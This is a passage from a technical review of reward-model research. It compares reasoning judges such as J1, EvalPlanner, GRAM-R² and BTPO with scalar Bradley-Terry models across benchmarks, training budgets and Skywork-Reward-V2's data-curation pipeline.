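|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 30.2 | 54.9 | 32.3 |
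| Each pair in one random order | 58.0 | 38.3 | 53.9 | 36.6 |
| Each pair in both orders | 58.8 | 39.1 | 57.3 | 42.0 |
| Both orders, consistency reward | 58.3 | 43.9 | 58.5 | 45.4 |

The consistency reward adds 4.8 points to the stricter PPE score but nothing to the average. The judge contradicts itself less often but is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Much of J1's improvement on JudgeBench is also in consistency. Training on both orders raises the official score by 9.7 points, from 32.3 to 42.0, but raises the average by only 2.4 points, which is within the noise on 350 pairs. This part of the gain only corrects an inconsistency that scalar models never had.

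### Scores at each size

J1 comes in three sizes, built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. The 8B and 70B versions below judge pairs. The 32B version is "multitask", meaning it was trained for both pairwise and pointwise judging. FollowBenchEval is a set of 205 pairs that Saha and colleagues made to test whether a judge detects when a response violates an instruction, such as a word limit. The PPE column combines the Preference and Correctness halves.

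| Model | PPE | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 8B | 59.8 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 | 48.3 | 61.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, no judge training | 65.8 | 85.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 | 52.2 | 64.3 |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 67.9 | 93.8 | 82.1 | 56.6 | 65.4 | 73.2 |
| J1 70B | 69.6 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 | 69.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, no judge training | 66.5 | 90.9 | 88.1 | 70.8 | 70.0 | 77.3 |
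| J1 32B, multitask | 71.8 | 93.6 | 90.3 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 80.8 |

EvalPlanner gains 8.9 points over the untrained Llama model and J1 gains 10.7, so offline training had already produced most of the improvement.

### How EvalPlanner learns from its own mistakes

EvalPlanner first writes an evaluation plan from the question alone, then applies it to both answers and gives a verdict. To collect training data, Saha and colleagues sampled five plans for each prompt and eight judgments for each plan, four with the answers in each order. They kept pairs of judgments in which one reached the right verdict and the other the wrong one.

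Training began with supervised fine-tuning on correct judgments, followed by two rounds of DPO. As *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) gives it, the DPO loss for a good output $y_c$ and a bad one $y_r$ is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in probability. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a different score, namely how much more likely the model has become to write the output. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training makes each token of a 500-token correct judgment 1% more likely and each token of an equally long wrong one 1% less likely. The difference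 inside the brackets is then about 1, and the loss falls to 0.313.

In EvalPlanner's formula, the two judgments in a pair share the same plan, so the plan's probability cancels out of the loss. The loss therefore directly trains only the part after the plan. Saha and colleagues nevertheless write that these pairs teach the model to plan better.

DPO can use outputs from any source, whereas GRPO needs fresh ones from the current model at every step. But according to *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, lowering the DPO loss does not guarantee any particular increase in expected reward. The collected judgments also go out of date as the judge improves. Saha and colleagues addressed this by having the judge write new judgments, on new prompts, before the second round, which puts EvalPlanner partway between offline and online training. With the same 22,000 pairs, the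 judge scored 93.9 on RewardBench after two rounds of training and 92.5 when trained in a single round. The 1.4-point gap suggests that fresh judgments help, though it could reflect variation between training runs.

A smaller experiment, with 2,500 maths prompts and Llama-3.1-70B, separates reasoning from learning by contrast:

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 84.0 |
| Bare verdicts | 86.2 |
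| Supervised fine-tuning on correct judgments | 86.8 |
| The same, then DPO | 90.5 |

Training a judge to imitate correct reasoning beats training it on verdicts alone by only 0.6 points, which is within the noise. DPO adds another 3.7 points. DPO also uses far more text, drawing on forty judgments per prompt where the supervised stage has one, but it still scored 88.8 with only twelve. Much of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning may therefore come from training on wrong judgments as well as right ones, which can also be done offline.

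### The 70B judges compared

Both 70B judges in the results table started from Llama-3.3-70B. The scoring rules match on most benchmarks, but apparently not on RM-Bench. The last column below gives the smallest gap detectable under Wang's rule, as a range where several items share a prompt.

| Benchmark | J1 | EvalPlanner | Gap | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 72.9 | 70.2 | +2.7 | 0.8 to 1.8 |
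| RewardBench | 93.3 | 93.8 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| RM-Bench | 82.7 | 82.1 | +0.6 | scoring differs |
| JudgeBench | 60.0 | 56.6 | +3.4 | 5.2 |
| FollowBenchEval | 69.3 | 65.4 | +3.9 | 6.4 |

J1's RM-Bench score comes from judging each pair in a single random order. Saha and colleagues counted EvalPlanner as correct only when it was right in both orders, which gave it 82.1, and Whitehouse and colleagues list the same score. Scoring EvalPlanner in one order would give it credit for about half of the pairs on which its verdict changes with the order. If that happened on just 2% of pairs, its score would rise by a point and J1's lead would disappear. J1 itself changes its verdict with the order on over 20% of pairs in both JudgeBench and PPE Correctness, so EvalPlanner is probably ahead on RM-Bench when both are scored the same way. The untrained Llama model's 69.5 also matches the stricter score in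 EvalPlanner's paper. If it is that score, J1's 13.2-point gain over the model is exaggerated.

J1 leads by 12 pairs on JudgeBench and 8 on FollowBenchEval. The judges are level on RewardBench, even though Whitehouse and colleagues selected their models on that benchmark and Saha and colleagues used separate validation data.

That leaves PPE Correctness, where J1's lead is probably real. The lead is largest in maths (4.3 points) and coding (3.8), and smallest in general knowledge (0.6). On PPE Preference, the combined scores imply a lead of only about 0.7 points.

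The difference is much clearer at 8 billion parameters, where J1 scores 59.2 on PPE Correctness and an 8B version of EvalPlanner scores 52.8, below the untrained Llama model's 54.7. Saha and colleagues developed the EvalPlanner recipe on 70B models, so it may suit small ones badly. Still, the 6.4-point gap is the best evidence here that online training can produce a better judge than offline training with similar data.

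Whitehouse and colleagues also compare J1 with a Llama-3.3-70B model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples of R1's reasoning. J1 scores 7.6 points higher on average, but the DeepSeek model was not trained as a judge, so the gap is weak evidence about how online and offline methods compare.

*Think-J* (2025), by Huang, He and colleagues, trains judges with DPO and three online methods, including GRPO. It calls GRPO the most robust because its training curves show rewards rising steadily, but those curves don't measure accuracy on unfamiliar pairs. The paper also credits GRPO with a well-functioning critic (a second network that predicts rewards), but standard GRPO has no critic.

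### Rewards, prompts and output formats

Whitehouse and colleagues tested most of their design choices on the 8B pairwise judge. Several averages in their tables don't match the individual scores, so the figures below are recalculated from the five benchmarks.

| Change | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | |
| Negative reward for a wrong verdict | 60.5 | −1.3 |
| Additional reward for correct formatting | 61.3 | −0.6 |
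| EvalPlanner's plan-and-execute prompt | 62.2 | +0.4 |
| Scores for both answers instead of a verdict | 61.3 | −0.6 |
| Scores and a verdict | 59.7 | −2.1 |
| No penalty for drifting from the starting model | 61.1 | −0.7 |
| Bonus for more varied output | 59.3 | −2.5 |

A gap has to reach about 1.8 points to be detectable, mainly because JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval are so small. Only two changes make a difference that large, and both do so largely because of FollowBenchEval, where they reduce the number of correctly judged pairs by 15 and 12. The prompt makes no clear difference, so EvalPlanner's separate planning step probably doesn't explain the gap between it and J1.

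GRPO standardises the rewards for each prompt, so replacing a reward of 0 with −1 shouldn't change anything. If three of five judgments are right, each right one gets an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong one −1.22 under both schemes. Unless some outputs received a third reward value, the runs with and without the negative reward used the same method. Yet their scores differ by 2.6 points on RM-Bench, 2.9 on JudgeBench and 6.3 on FollowBenchEval, though by only 0.3 on RewardBench. Variation between training runs may therefore be well above half a point on some benchmarks.

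Sampling noise at test time is much smaller. Over eight random seeds, the 70B judge's score on PPE Correctness had a spread of 0.1 points.

J1's judgments are fairly short. Those from the 8B pairwise judges settle at around 500 tokens during training, and those from the pointwise judge at 300 to 400, since it has no second answer to discuss. The bonus for varied output made judgments longer but more repetitive, and accuracy fell. None of these experiments varied length alone, so they can't show whether longer reasoning would help.

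### Pairwise and pointwise versions

Whitehouse and colleagues report that pairwise judges do better than pointwise judges when they see each pair in one random order, but worse under position-consistent scoring. Most of this disagreement comes from how the two measures treat undecided cases. The last column below instead gives half credit for ties and for verdicts that change with the order.

| 32B judge on PPE Correctness | One order | Consistent | Half credit |
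|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 74.6 | 65.2 | 74.4 |
| Pointwise | | 69.3 | 75.8 |
| Multitask, judging pairs | 76.8 | 67.0 | 76.5 |
| Multitask, judging single answers | | 70.6 | 75.9 |

On this measure, all four score within about 2 points of each other. Multitask training adds 2.1 points to pairwise judging and almost nothing to pointwise judging.

Repeated sampling helps pointwise judges much more than pairwise judges, because averaged scores rarely tie. With 32 samples, the 70B pointwise judge rises from 65.0 to 74.8 on PPE Correctness, while majority voting raises the pairwise judge only from 72.9 to 73.7. Pointwise judges are also easier to use for training rewards.

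### A scalar model trained on the same pairs

J1's experiments include the comparison that RM-R1's lacked, a Bradley-Terry model with the same base (Llama-3.1-8B) and the same training pairs as the judge. The paper appears to have swapped two column headings in this table, since the judge's 73.4 under "JudgeBench" is its RM-Bench score everywhere else. With the headings corrected, the results are:

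| Model | PPE | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 57.5 | 82.6 | 74.0 | 51.1 | 67.8 |
| J1 8B | 59.8 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 58.5 | 68.8 |

J1's scores on the last two benchmarks are far above its position-consistent 42.0 and 48.3, so this table seems to use a rule that doesn't penalise J1 for changing its verdict when the responses swap places. J1 leads by 2.6 points on average. Its leads on PPE, RewardBench and JudgeBench are probably real for these two models, while RM-Bench is a draw. The paper puts the largest gain on RM-Bench, but with the headings corrected it is on JudgeBench. The advantage is modest for a judge that writes hundreds of tokens per pair. Both models were trained on only 22,000 synthetic pairs, far fewer than most scalar models use.

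### How far the gain depends on the base model

The 70B version of J1 averages 13.2 points more than the 8B version, which is more than the 70B model gains from training. The trained 8B judge matches the untrained 70B model on RewardBench, 85.7 to 85.4, but trails it by 6.0 points on PPE and 6.6 on JudgeBench. Training also helps the 8B model most on RewardBench, where it gains 16.2 points and the 70B model gains 7.9. On PPE Correctness, which depends more on solving the problem, the 8B model gains 4.5 points and the 70B model gains 7.2. Training seems able to teach a small model how to compare answers, but it can't make up for knowledge or reasoning skills the model lacks.

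Model family matters even more than size. Without any judge training, Qwen3-32B averages 77.3, 2.3 points above the fully trained J1 70B. Qwen3-32B already reasons at length before answering, and J1's training adds only 3.5 points to its average. On JudgeBench the gain is 0.6 points, or two more pairs judged correctly.

The exception is PPE Correctness, where multitask training raises Qwen's score from 66.5 to 76.8. The starting score looks oddly low for a model that gets 70.8% of JudgeBench's hard pairs right in both orders. Whitehouse and colleagues capped outputs at 4,096 tokens, which may have lowered the score by cutting off the untrained model's reasoning before it reached a verdict. If so, part of the 10.3-point gain came from learning to finish within the limit.

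## Later comparisons of scalar and reasoning models on the same base and data

J1 and the scalar model it was compared with had the same base model and training pairs, so they were more closely matched than the models in most such comparisons. But J1 still took far more compute to run because it wrote out its reasoning.

### What a matched comparison holds fixed

A fair test of reasoning judges against scalar models should give both the same base model and preference pairs, and should also equalise two budgets that papers rarely mention.

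GRPO samples several judgments for every pair, so reinforcement learning on 20,000 pairs takes far more computation than one pass of scalar training. A developer could use the extra computation to train a scalar model on more pairs or to train a larger one.

The other is computation at inference, when the trained model scores answers. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), lists one comparison in which the generative model took five times as long as the scalar model, and another in which it generated about 900 tokens and the scalar model generated one. The same amount of computation could run a much larger scalar model, but none of the studies below tests one.

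Most studies do not match both the base model and the training data. DeepSeek trained its in-house scalar model from the same base as its judge, but not on all of the same data. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a scalar model on 317,000 pairs and a reinforcement-learned judge on 3% of them, so the gap between the two is weak evidence about either method.

### One model that judges with and without reasoning

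Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained a single model to judge in two ways. In fast mode it reads both answers and immediately outputs A or B. In slow mode the word "tie" at the end of the prompt makes it reason before judging. They trained both modes on the same 20,000 pairs, a sample of RM-R1's data that is about three-quarters chat and one-quarter maths and code. They first trained the fast mode with supervised learning, then the slow mode with GRPO, which left the fast mode almost unchanged.

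The fast mode takes both answers as input together, so it isn't a scalar model in the usual sense. The experiment compares reasoning with no reasoning on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, fast only | 85.9 | 77.7 | 67.0 | 76.9 | |
| 4B, slow only | 90.5 | 84.6 | 69.4 | 81.5 | |
| 4B, combined | 90.5 | 84.5 | 69.3 | 81.4 | 19.2% |
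| 8B, fast only | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 | |
| 8B, slow only | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 | |
| 8B, combined | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 | 22.5% |

Reasoning adds 4.6 points at the smaller size and 6.6 at the larger. Wu and colleagues also report, unusually, how often each 8B mode was right where the other was wrong, the counts needed for a paired test. Of 5,970 RewardBench decisions (each pair in both orders), only the slow mode was right in 671 and only the fast mode in 402, a gap of 4.5 points with a standard error of at most 0.8. The gap is 7.8 points on RM-Bench, with a standard error of at most 1.1, and 7.6 points on JudgeBench, with a standard error between 2.5 and 3.5. All three gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, although the 4B model's 2.4-point gap on JudgeBench could be.

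The 8B judge takes 0.12 seconds per verdict in fast mode and 27 seconds in slow mode, about 230 times as long. A larger fast judge wouldn't obviously have been a better use of the extra compute, though, since going from 4 to 8 billion parameters adds only 0.7 points in fast mode.

The fast mode may be a weak opponent, though. It scores 88.1 on RewardBench's easy Chat section, where Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scalar model from 2024 scores 95.8. The training loss could be part of the reason. As the paper writes it, the Bradley-Terry formula takes the probabilities of the letters A and B in place of unbounded scores:

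$$L = -\log \sigma\big(P(\text{right letter}) - P(\text{wrong letter})\big).$$

The difference in brackets always lies between −1 and 1. If the model gives the right letter a probability of only 1%, the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap between the two letters' underlying scores is about 0.014, compared with 0.99 if the formula used those scores directly. So this loss hardly corrects the most confident mistakes, unlike the ordinary scalar loss. The same results table includes a scalar model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on far more data, which averages 83.2. A better-trained model that doesn't reason might close much of the 6.6-point gap.

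The gap doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone, either. Qwen3 already reasons before any judge training, and Wu and colleagues don't report how well it judges without that training. When they use reinforcement learning without the supervised stage, the 8B judge averages 80.6, which is 3.6 points less than with both stages, and the 4B judge falls to 55.1 on JudgeBench because it often fails to reach a verdict.

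Comparing these RM-Bench scores with other papers' requires care, because Wu and colleagues count every item equally, while RM-R1 and most others average the scores for the four subjects. Averaged by subject, the 8B slow mode scores 85.9 instead of 88.2, and its lead over the 8B judge from *Think Twice* shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.9. The evaluation by Wu and colleagues also has 7,962 decisions, or six per prompt, while the full benchmark has nine comparisons per prompt, or eighteen decisions if each comparison is judged in both orders. If the six decisions are three comparisons in both orders, they may pair only answers in the same style. That would explain why the scores barely differ between "easy" and "hard" comparisons (89.5 and 87.4), while RM-R1's differ by more than 12 points.

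The combined mode gives the fast verdict first and reasons only when two measures of confidence are both low. The first measure is the difference between the probabilities of A and B, with a threshold of 0.642 for the 8B model. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, the fast verdict stands. If they are 60% and 40%, the outcome depends on the second measure, which is based on how much probability the model gives to tokens other than A and B.

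This saves 22.5% of the tokens without lowering accuracy. The saving is largest on RewardBench (39%) and small on JudgeBench (6%), where few pairs are easy. In Wu and colleagues' ablation, using the first measure alone saves 41% of the tokens and lowers average accuracy by 0.1 points. That looks better than using both measures, which they say gives the best trade-off.

### GRAM-R² and its extra data

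A much larger experiment does include true scalar models. In *GRAM-R²*, Chenglong Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning judge from LLaMA-3.1-8B and report that it beat a scalar model by 10.1 points on RM-Bench and a plain generative model by 6.9. (Sida Wang, the source of the rule for detectable gaps, is a different researcher.) All three models used the same million labelled pairs, which contain no reasoning, so the plain generative model presumably learned to give only verdicts.

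| Model, from LLaMA-3.1-8B | RM-Bench | Chat | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 76.0 | 70.2 | 78.3 |
| Generative, bare verdict | 79.2 | 74.8 | 81.1 |
| GRAM-R² | 85.7 | 76.0 | 89.8 |
| GRAM-R², 16 votes | 86.1 | 76.3 | 90.4 |

The headline gains belong to the last row, which pools 16 judgments. With one judgment per pair they are 9.7 and 6.5 points.

Wang and colleagues trained GRAM-R² without reinforcement learning. They first trained a separate model, based on Qwen3-14B, to explain why a given label is right, using 40,500 examples from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people had written out their reasons. This explainer then wrote a rationale for each of the million labelled pairs, and the judge learned to reproduce both the rationale and the verdict. In each of three subsequent rounds of self-training, the judge labelled 500,000 new pairs from Stack Exchange, the explainer wrote rationales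 for those labels, and the judge trained on the result. Finally, they fine-tuned the judge on HelpSteer3's human-written reasons.

The judge had 1.5 million additional pairs, help from a larger model of another family, and human-written reasons, so its 6.5-point gain over the bare-verdict model combines the effects of all three with that of reasoning. Wang and colleagues also trained versions on increasing amounts of data and found the largest improvements between none and 1.5 million examples, a range that covers all the labelled pairs and the first third of the unlabelled ones. Accuracy generally kept rising beyond that range. The unlabelled data therefore explains part of the gain, probably a minor part, though nobody gave the scalar model comparable extra data.

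The cleanest comparison in the table is between the two baselines. On identical labelled pairs, the bare-verdict model beats the scalar model by 3.2 points at 8 billion parameters and by 1.5 points at 3 billion. *RRC* (2026) also finds that a generative model ranks answers clearly better than a scalar one when both are trained from LLaMA-3.2-3B on the same preference dataset. A generative model can evidently outperform a scalar one even without reasoning.

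The JudgeBench scores from *GRAM-R²* are harder to believe. Its 8B scalar baseline gets 88.2% of the knowledge pairs right, while Skywork's scalar model, built on the same base, gets 59.1% and o3-mini at high effort gets 67.5%. Overlap between the training pairs and the test is one possible cause of the baseline's high score.

### Training the reasoning judge with the scalar model's loss

Most reinforcement-learned judges earn a reward for naming the right answer, which discards the probabilities that scalar training relies on. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, put them back. Their judge, BTPO, reads one answer at a time and writes some thoughts about it. A follow-up prompt asks whether the answer is good, and the probability of "Yes" becomes the score. If $p^+$ is that probability for the chosen answer, averaged over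 several sampled thoughts, and $p^-$ is the same for the rejected one, then

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{p^+}{p^+ + p^-},$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\log p$ as the score. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla L = -\frac{p^-}{p^+ + p^-}\,\big(\nabla \log p^+ - \nabla \log p^-\big).$$

The fraction in front is the probability that the judge currently assigns to the wrong outcome. If the chosen answer averages 0.6 and the rejected one 0.2, the fraction is 0.25. If the averages are reversed, it is 0.75 and the correction is three times as strong. A verdict-based reward does not weight corrections by this probability.

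The training update weights each thought in proportion to the probability of "Yes" it led to. If four thoughts about the chosen answer lead to probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, they receive 38%, 33%, 21% and 8% of the weight. For thoughts about the rejected answer, the update goes in the opposite direction.

Feng and colleagues compared five methods on four base models (Qwen2.5 at 3B and 7B, Llama at 3B and 8B). For each task, every method trained on the same 14,000 to 20,000 pairs. The table shows averages over the four base models. Pairwise judges see each test pair in both orders and their two scores are averaged, so chance is 50% for every method.

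| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 67.9 | 59.5 | 79.6 |
| Pairwise, bare verdict | 68.0 | 51.0 | 75.2 |
| Pairwise reasoning, GRPO | 63.6 | 51.7 | 51.0 |
| Pointwise reasoning, GRPO | 57.2 | 50.0 | 52.7 |
| BTPO | 70.4 | 61.4 | 84.7 |

BTPO beats the scalar model on every task and every base. With 784 to 1,000 test pairs per task, only five of the twelve gaps, including all four in maths, are individually detectable under Sida Wang's rule, but a lead in all twelve comparisons is still fairly convincing.

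An ablation on the 3B Llama model suggests that the improvement comes from the trained reasoning. A scalar model that was also given reasoning generated in advance by the untrained Llama gained less than a point on instruction following and maths, and nothing on the third task. Removing the weighting fraction from BTPO lowered its maths score from 81.6 to 62.1, below the scalar model's 77.2.

The GRPO results are much stranger. J1 used the same algorithm on the same Llama-3.1-8B and beat the scalar model it was compared with, but here the pairwise GRPO judge scores 30 points below the scalar model in maths. Scores at chance look like a failed training run, because the maths pairs come from school and competition problems, many of which a 7B Qwen model can solve, so even an untrained judge should do better than guessing. The paper also reports every score below 50% as 50%, so some of these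 judges may have done worse than chance, which usually means that they gave no readable verdict.

Feng and colleagues had skipped supervised training before GRPO, so they tested this explanation on the published 7B RM-R1, which had been through both stages. It scored 62.7, 52.2 and 55.0, and further training on their data barely changed these scores. They conclude that training with verdict rewards neglects preference modelling. But the same model scores 67.0 on RM-Bench's maths comparisons and 86.7 on RewardBench's reasoning section. BTPO's set-up caps reasoning at 1,000 tokens, and RM-R1's own limit is eight times that. If the cap applied to RM-R1 too, it would have cut off many judgments before the verdict.

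Independent evidence indicates that verdict rewards are noisy. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compares judges' written criticisms with people's and finds that, when the reasoning-based 7B RM-R1 picks the right answer, its criticisms are flawed 44% of the time. Adding a reward for matching human criticisms raised a 7B judge's average over seven test sets from 61.6 to 63.4, with the same base model and pairs. (The paper lists 64.8, which the seven scores don't support.) The gain is modest, and verdict rewards plainly work without the addition, so the result doesn't suggest that they leave a judge at chance.

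The source of the test pairs also affects the comparison. Feng and colleagues test each model on pairs much like its training pairs, where scalar models do best. *GRAM* (2025) trained scalar and generative models on the same data and found the scalar one better on familiar pairs and the generative one better on unfamiliar pairs. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) describes the same pattern and attributes it to overfitting by the scalar model. J1's matched comparison used benchmarks unlike its training data, so the two studies may disagree partly because J1's tests favored the generative model and Feng and colleagues' tests favored the scalar one. BTPO beat the scalar model on familiar pairs, but it has no results on any standard benchmark.

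### Supervised training on 2.5 million examples

Filtered supervised training would give developers a cheaper and more stable option if it could match reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek-GRM's ablation, each method added about the same amount on its own. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried supervised training with far more data than any reinforcement-learned judge covered here. Their FARE models learned from 2.5 million examples, a third of them pairwise comparisons, while J1 learned from 22,000.

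The method is rejection sampling in rounds. The current judge generates four judgments for each example in a batch. The researchers keep one correct judgment at random, discard the example if all four are wrong, fine-tune the judge on what remains, and repeat with a new batch. As in reinforcement learning, the judge trains on its own outputs, but only on the correct ones.

| Model | Judge training | JudgeBench, both orders | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench |
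|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 8B (Llama) | reinforcement learning | 42.0 | 59.2 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 52.3 | 64.8 | 79.9 |
| FARE-8B (Qwen3) | rejection sampling | 55.7 | 63.8 | 79.2 |
| J1 70B (Llama) | reinforcement learning | 60.0 | 72.8 | 82.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | none | 59.4 | 71.7 | 89.9 |
| FARE-20B (gpt-oss) | rejection sampling | 64.3 | 74.4 | 90.5 |
| J1 32B (Qwen3) | reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.8 | 90.3 |

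FARE-8B scores far higher than J1 at the same size, and FARE-20B beats a J1 model more than three times as large. Xu and colleagues present these results as evidence that data matters more than method, but Qwen3-8B without further training also beats J1 8B on all three benchmarks and narrowly beats FARE-8B on two of them. FARE-8B started from a less trained version of Qwen3-8B, which explains why it only matched the ordinary chat model after training on 2.5 million examples. It gained 7.4, 3.3 and 1.1 points over that starting version on the three benchmarks.

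FARE-20B gained 4.9, 2.7 and 0.6 points over gpt-oss-20B, but only the 2.7-point gain is clearly larger than the noise. J1 made larger gains from reinforcement learning on Llama, but Llama is a weaker base and had more room to improve. The 32B version of J1, whose base is as recent as FARE-20B's, still scores higher on JudgeBench and PPE Correctness, though it uses about nine times as many parameters per token. Supervised judges can therefore match reinforcement-learned judges of the same size in published results. Xu and colleagues didn't run reinforcement learning on either of their base models, so it is unknown whether supervised judges would also match reinforcement-learned ones trained from the same base.

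### The gaps by domain

The table lists the gaps between models that share a base and at least the labelled pairs. The first six rows are RM-Bench scores. The last two are averages over four bases on the test sets of Feng and colleagues, whose first task combines chat and safety.

| Comparison | Chat | Safety | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow over fast mode, Qwen3-4B | +0.8 | +1.3 | +14.1 | +4.1 |
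| Slow over fast mode, Qwen3-8B | +1.2 | +1.4 | +13.7 | +10.9 |
| GRAM-R² over bare verdict, Llama 3B (extra data) | +2.1 | | +16.7 | |
| GRAM-R² over bare verdict, Llama 8B (extra data) | +1.2 | | +8.7 | |
| Bare verdict over scalar, Llama 3B | +1.8 | | +1.5 | |
| Bare verdict over scalar, Llama 8B | +4.6 | | +2.8 | |
| BTPO over scalar | +2.5 (with safety) | | +5.1 | |
| Pairwise GRPO over scalar | −4.3 (with safety) | | −28.6 | |

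Excluding the GRPO runs that seem to have failed, reasoning helps most in maths. In code, only the 8B gap is large enough to trust. RM-Bench has so few chat prompts that a chat gap might need to reach 6 points to be detectable, and no chat gap is that large.

On RewardBench, the 8B model's slow mode scores 6.3 points higher than its fast mode on the easy Chat section, but only 0.8 points higher on Chat Hard. Reasoning should help more with hard pairs, so the larger gain on easy pairs is probably due to the fast mode's poor performance on them.

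## Skywork-Reward-V2 and the choice of scalar opponents

Most of the scalar models that reasoning judges have beaten date from 2024, and many were trained on the same public data. In July 2025 the company Skywork released Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of eight scalar models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues trained them with the plain Bradley-Terry loss and focused on the training pairs. On the three benchmarks that RM-R1 reports, the 4-billion-parameter version averages 85.2, compared with 81.5 for RM-R1's best 32-billion-parameter judge.

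### From 40 million pairs to 26 million

Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. In over 99% of the pairs, language models wrote the prompt, the answers or both. Many of the original labels are unreliable, so the team spent most of its effort deciding which to trust.

Human annotators checked a small share of the pairs. For each pair, they saw a language model's notes on the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain. They could use search engines and strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, but weren't allowed to rely entirely on a model. Fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 labels in total, at 10 to 70 cents each.

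The first stage is a loop. A scalar model trains on labels from language models, and the human labels serve as its test. If $p$ is the probability that the scalar model gives to the human's choice, the pipeline looks for $k$ similar pairs in the unchecked pool, where

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

For each pair the scalar model gets wrong, the pipeline retrieves eight similar pairs. It retrieves four for a pair the model gets right with 60% confidence, and one at 95%. A panel of language models then labels the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. Each language model votes several times, and the pipeline merges the votes across models. It then retrains the scalar model on the larger set and repeats the process.

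The second stage handles the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. It uses two scalar models, the best one from the first stage and one trained only on human-verified pairs. The stage keeps an original label if the second model agrees with it and either the first model or the panel does too. Where the first model disagrees with a label, the panel can relabel the pair. Liu and colleagues kept 26 million pairs this way. For one experimental model, they also trained on pairs from the discarded 14 million with the labels reversed.

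They then checked samples of the result by hand. People agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. About one in seven of the kept labels may therefore be wrong, but this evidently doesn't stop the models from learning. When the filter was Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scalar model from 2024, people agreed with only 69% of the kept labels and 57% of the reversed ones.

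The final panel included reasoning models and agents with web search, so these scalar models learned partly from judges that reason. When Liu and colleagues used their annotating models together as a judge, the ensemble averaged 86.0 over seven benchmarks. The Qwen3-8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 averages 79.3 and trails the ensemble on all seven. Training seems to have distilled the judges' verdicts into the scalar model without their reasoning. The annotating models do the reasoning once, when they label the training data, and the finished model doesn't have to repeat it for every answer it scores.

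### What the curation adds

Liu and colleagues tracked how the average benchmark score changed over eight rounds of curation, using an early 16-million-pair version of the data.

| Training data | At the start | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs, no filtering | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered by models alone, plus reversed pairs | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
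| Filtered with human guidance, plus reversed pairs | 73.0 | 83.0 |

More data barely helps without curation. A model given 12 million more uncurated pairs in the second stage didn't beat the one trained on the small starting set. Reversing the discarded labels added 4.0 points when people guided the filter and 0.3 when they didn't, presumably because only the guided filter is good at identifying backwards labels.

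A smaller experiment varied what the annotators had to work with. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose from 71.0 to 71.4. Adding notes on each task raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure, with search and language models as tools, raised it to 74.2. Most of the 3.2-point gain therefore came from better tools rather than human judgment alone. Another experiment measured a 2.3-point gain from human curation, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

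The tools also mattered when Liu and colleagues relabelled the human-verified pairs by different methods. On objective questions, people without language models matched the original labels 81% of the time, and language models without human guidance did so 75% of the time. The combination of human guidance, language models and retrieved examples reached 93%. This test somewhat favours the combination, because the people who made the original labels had also used language models.

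Pooling public datasets did not improve on the best single one. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 public datasets, and the best averaged 69.4 over the seven benchmarks. A model trained on all the datasets together averaged 68.9.

Relatively few good pairs, however, can train a strong model. After training on 1.8% of the early mixture, or about 290,000 pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model had a higher average than INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the previous best. That is still four times as many pairs as RM-R1 used. This result also comes from partway through one training run, and choosing those pairs required the whole curation process.

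### RM-R1's headline against newer scalar models

The comparison below leaves out the two versions built on Llama-3.1-8B. They score highest, but they are also the most strongly suspected of benefiting from leaked test items.

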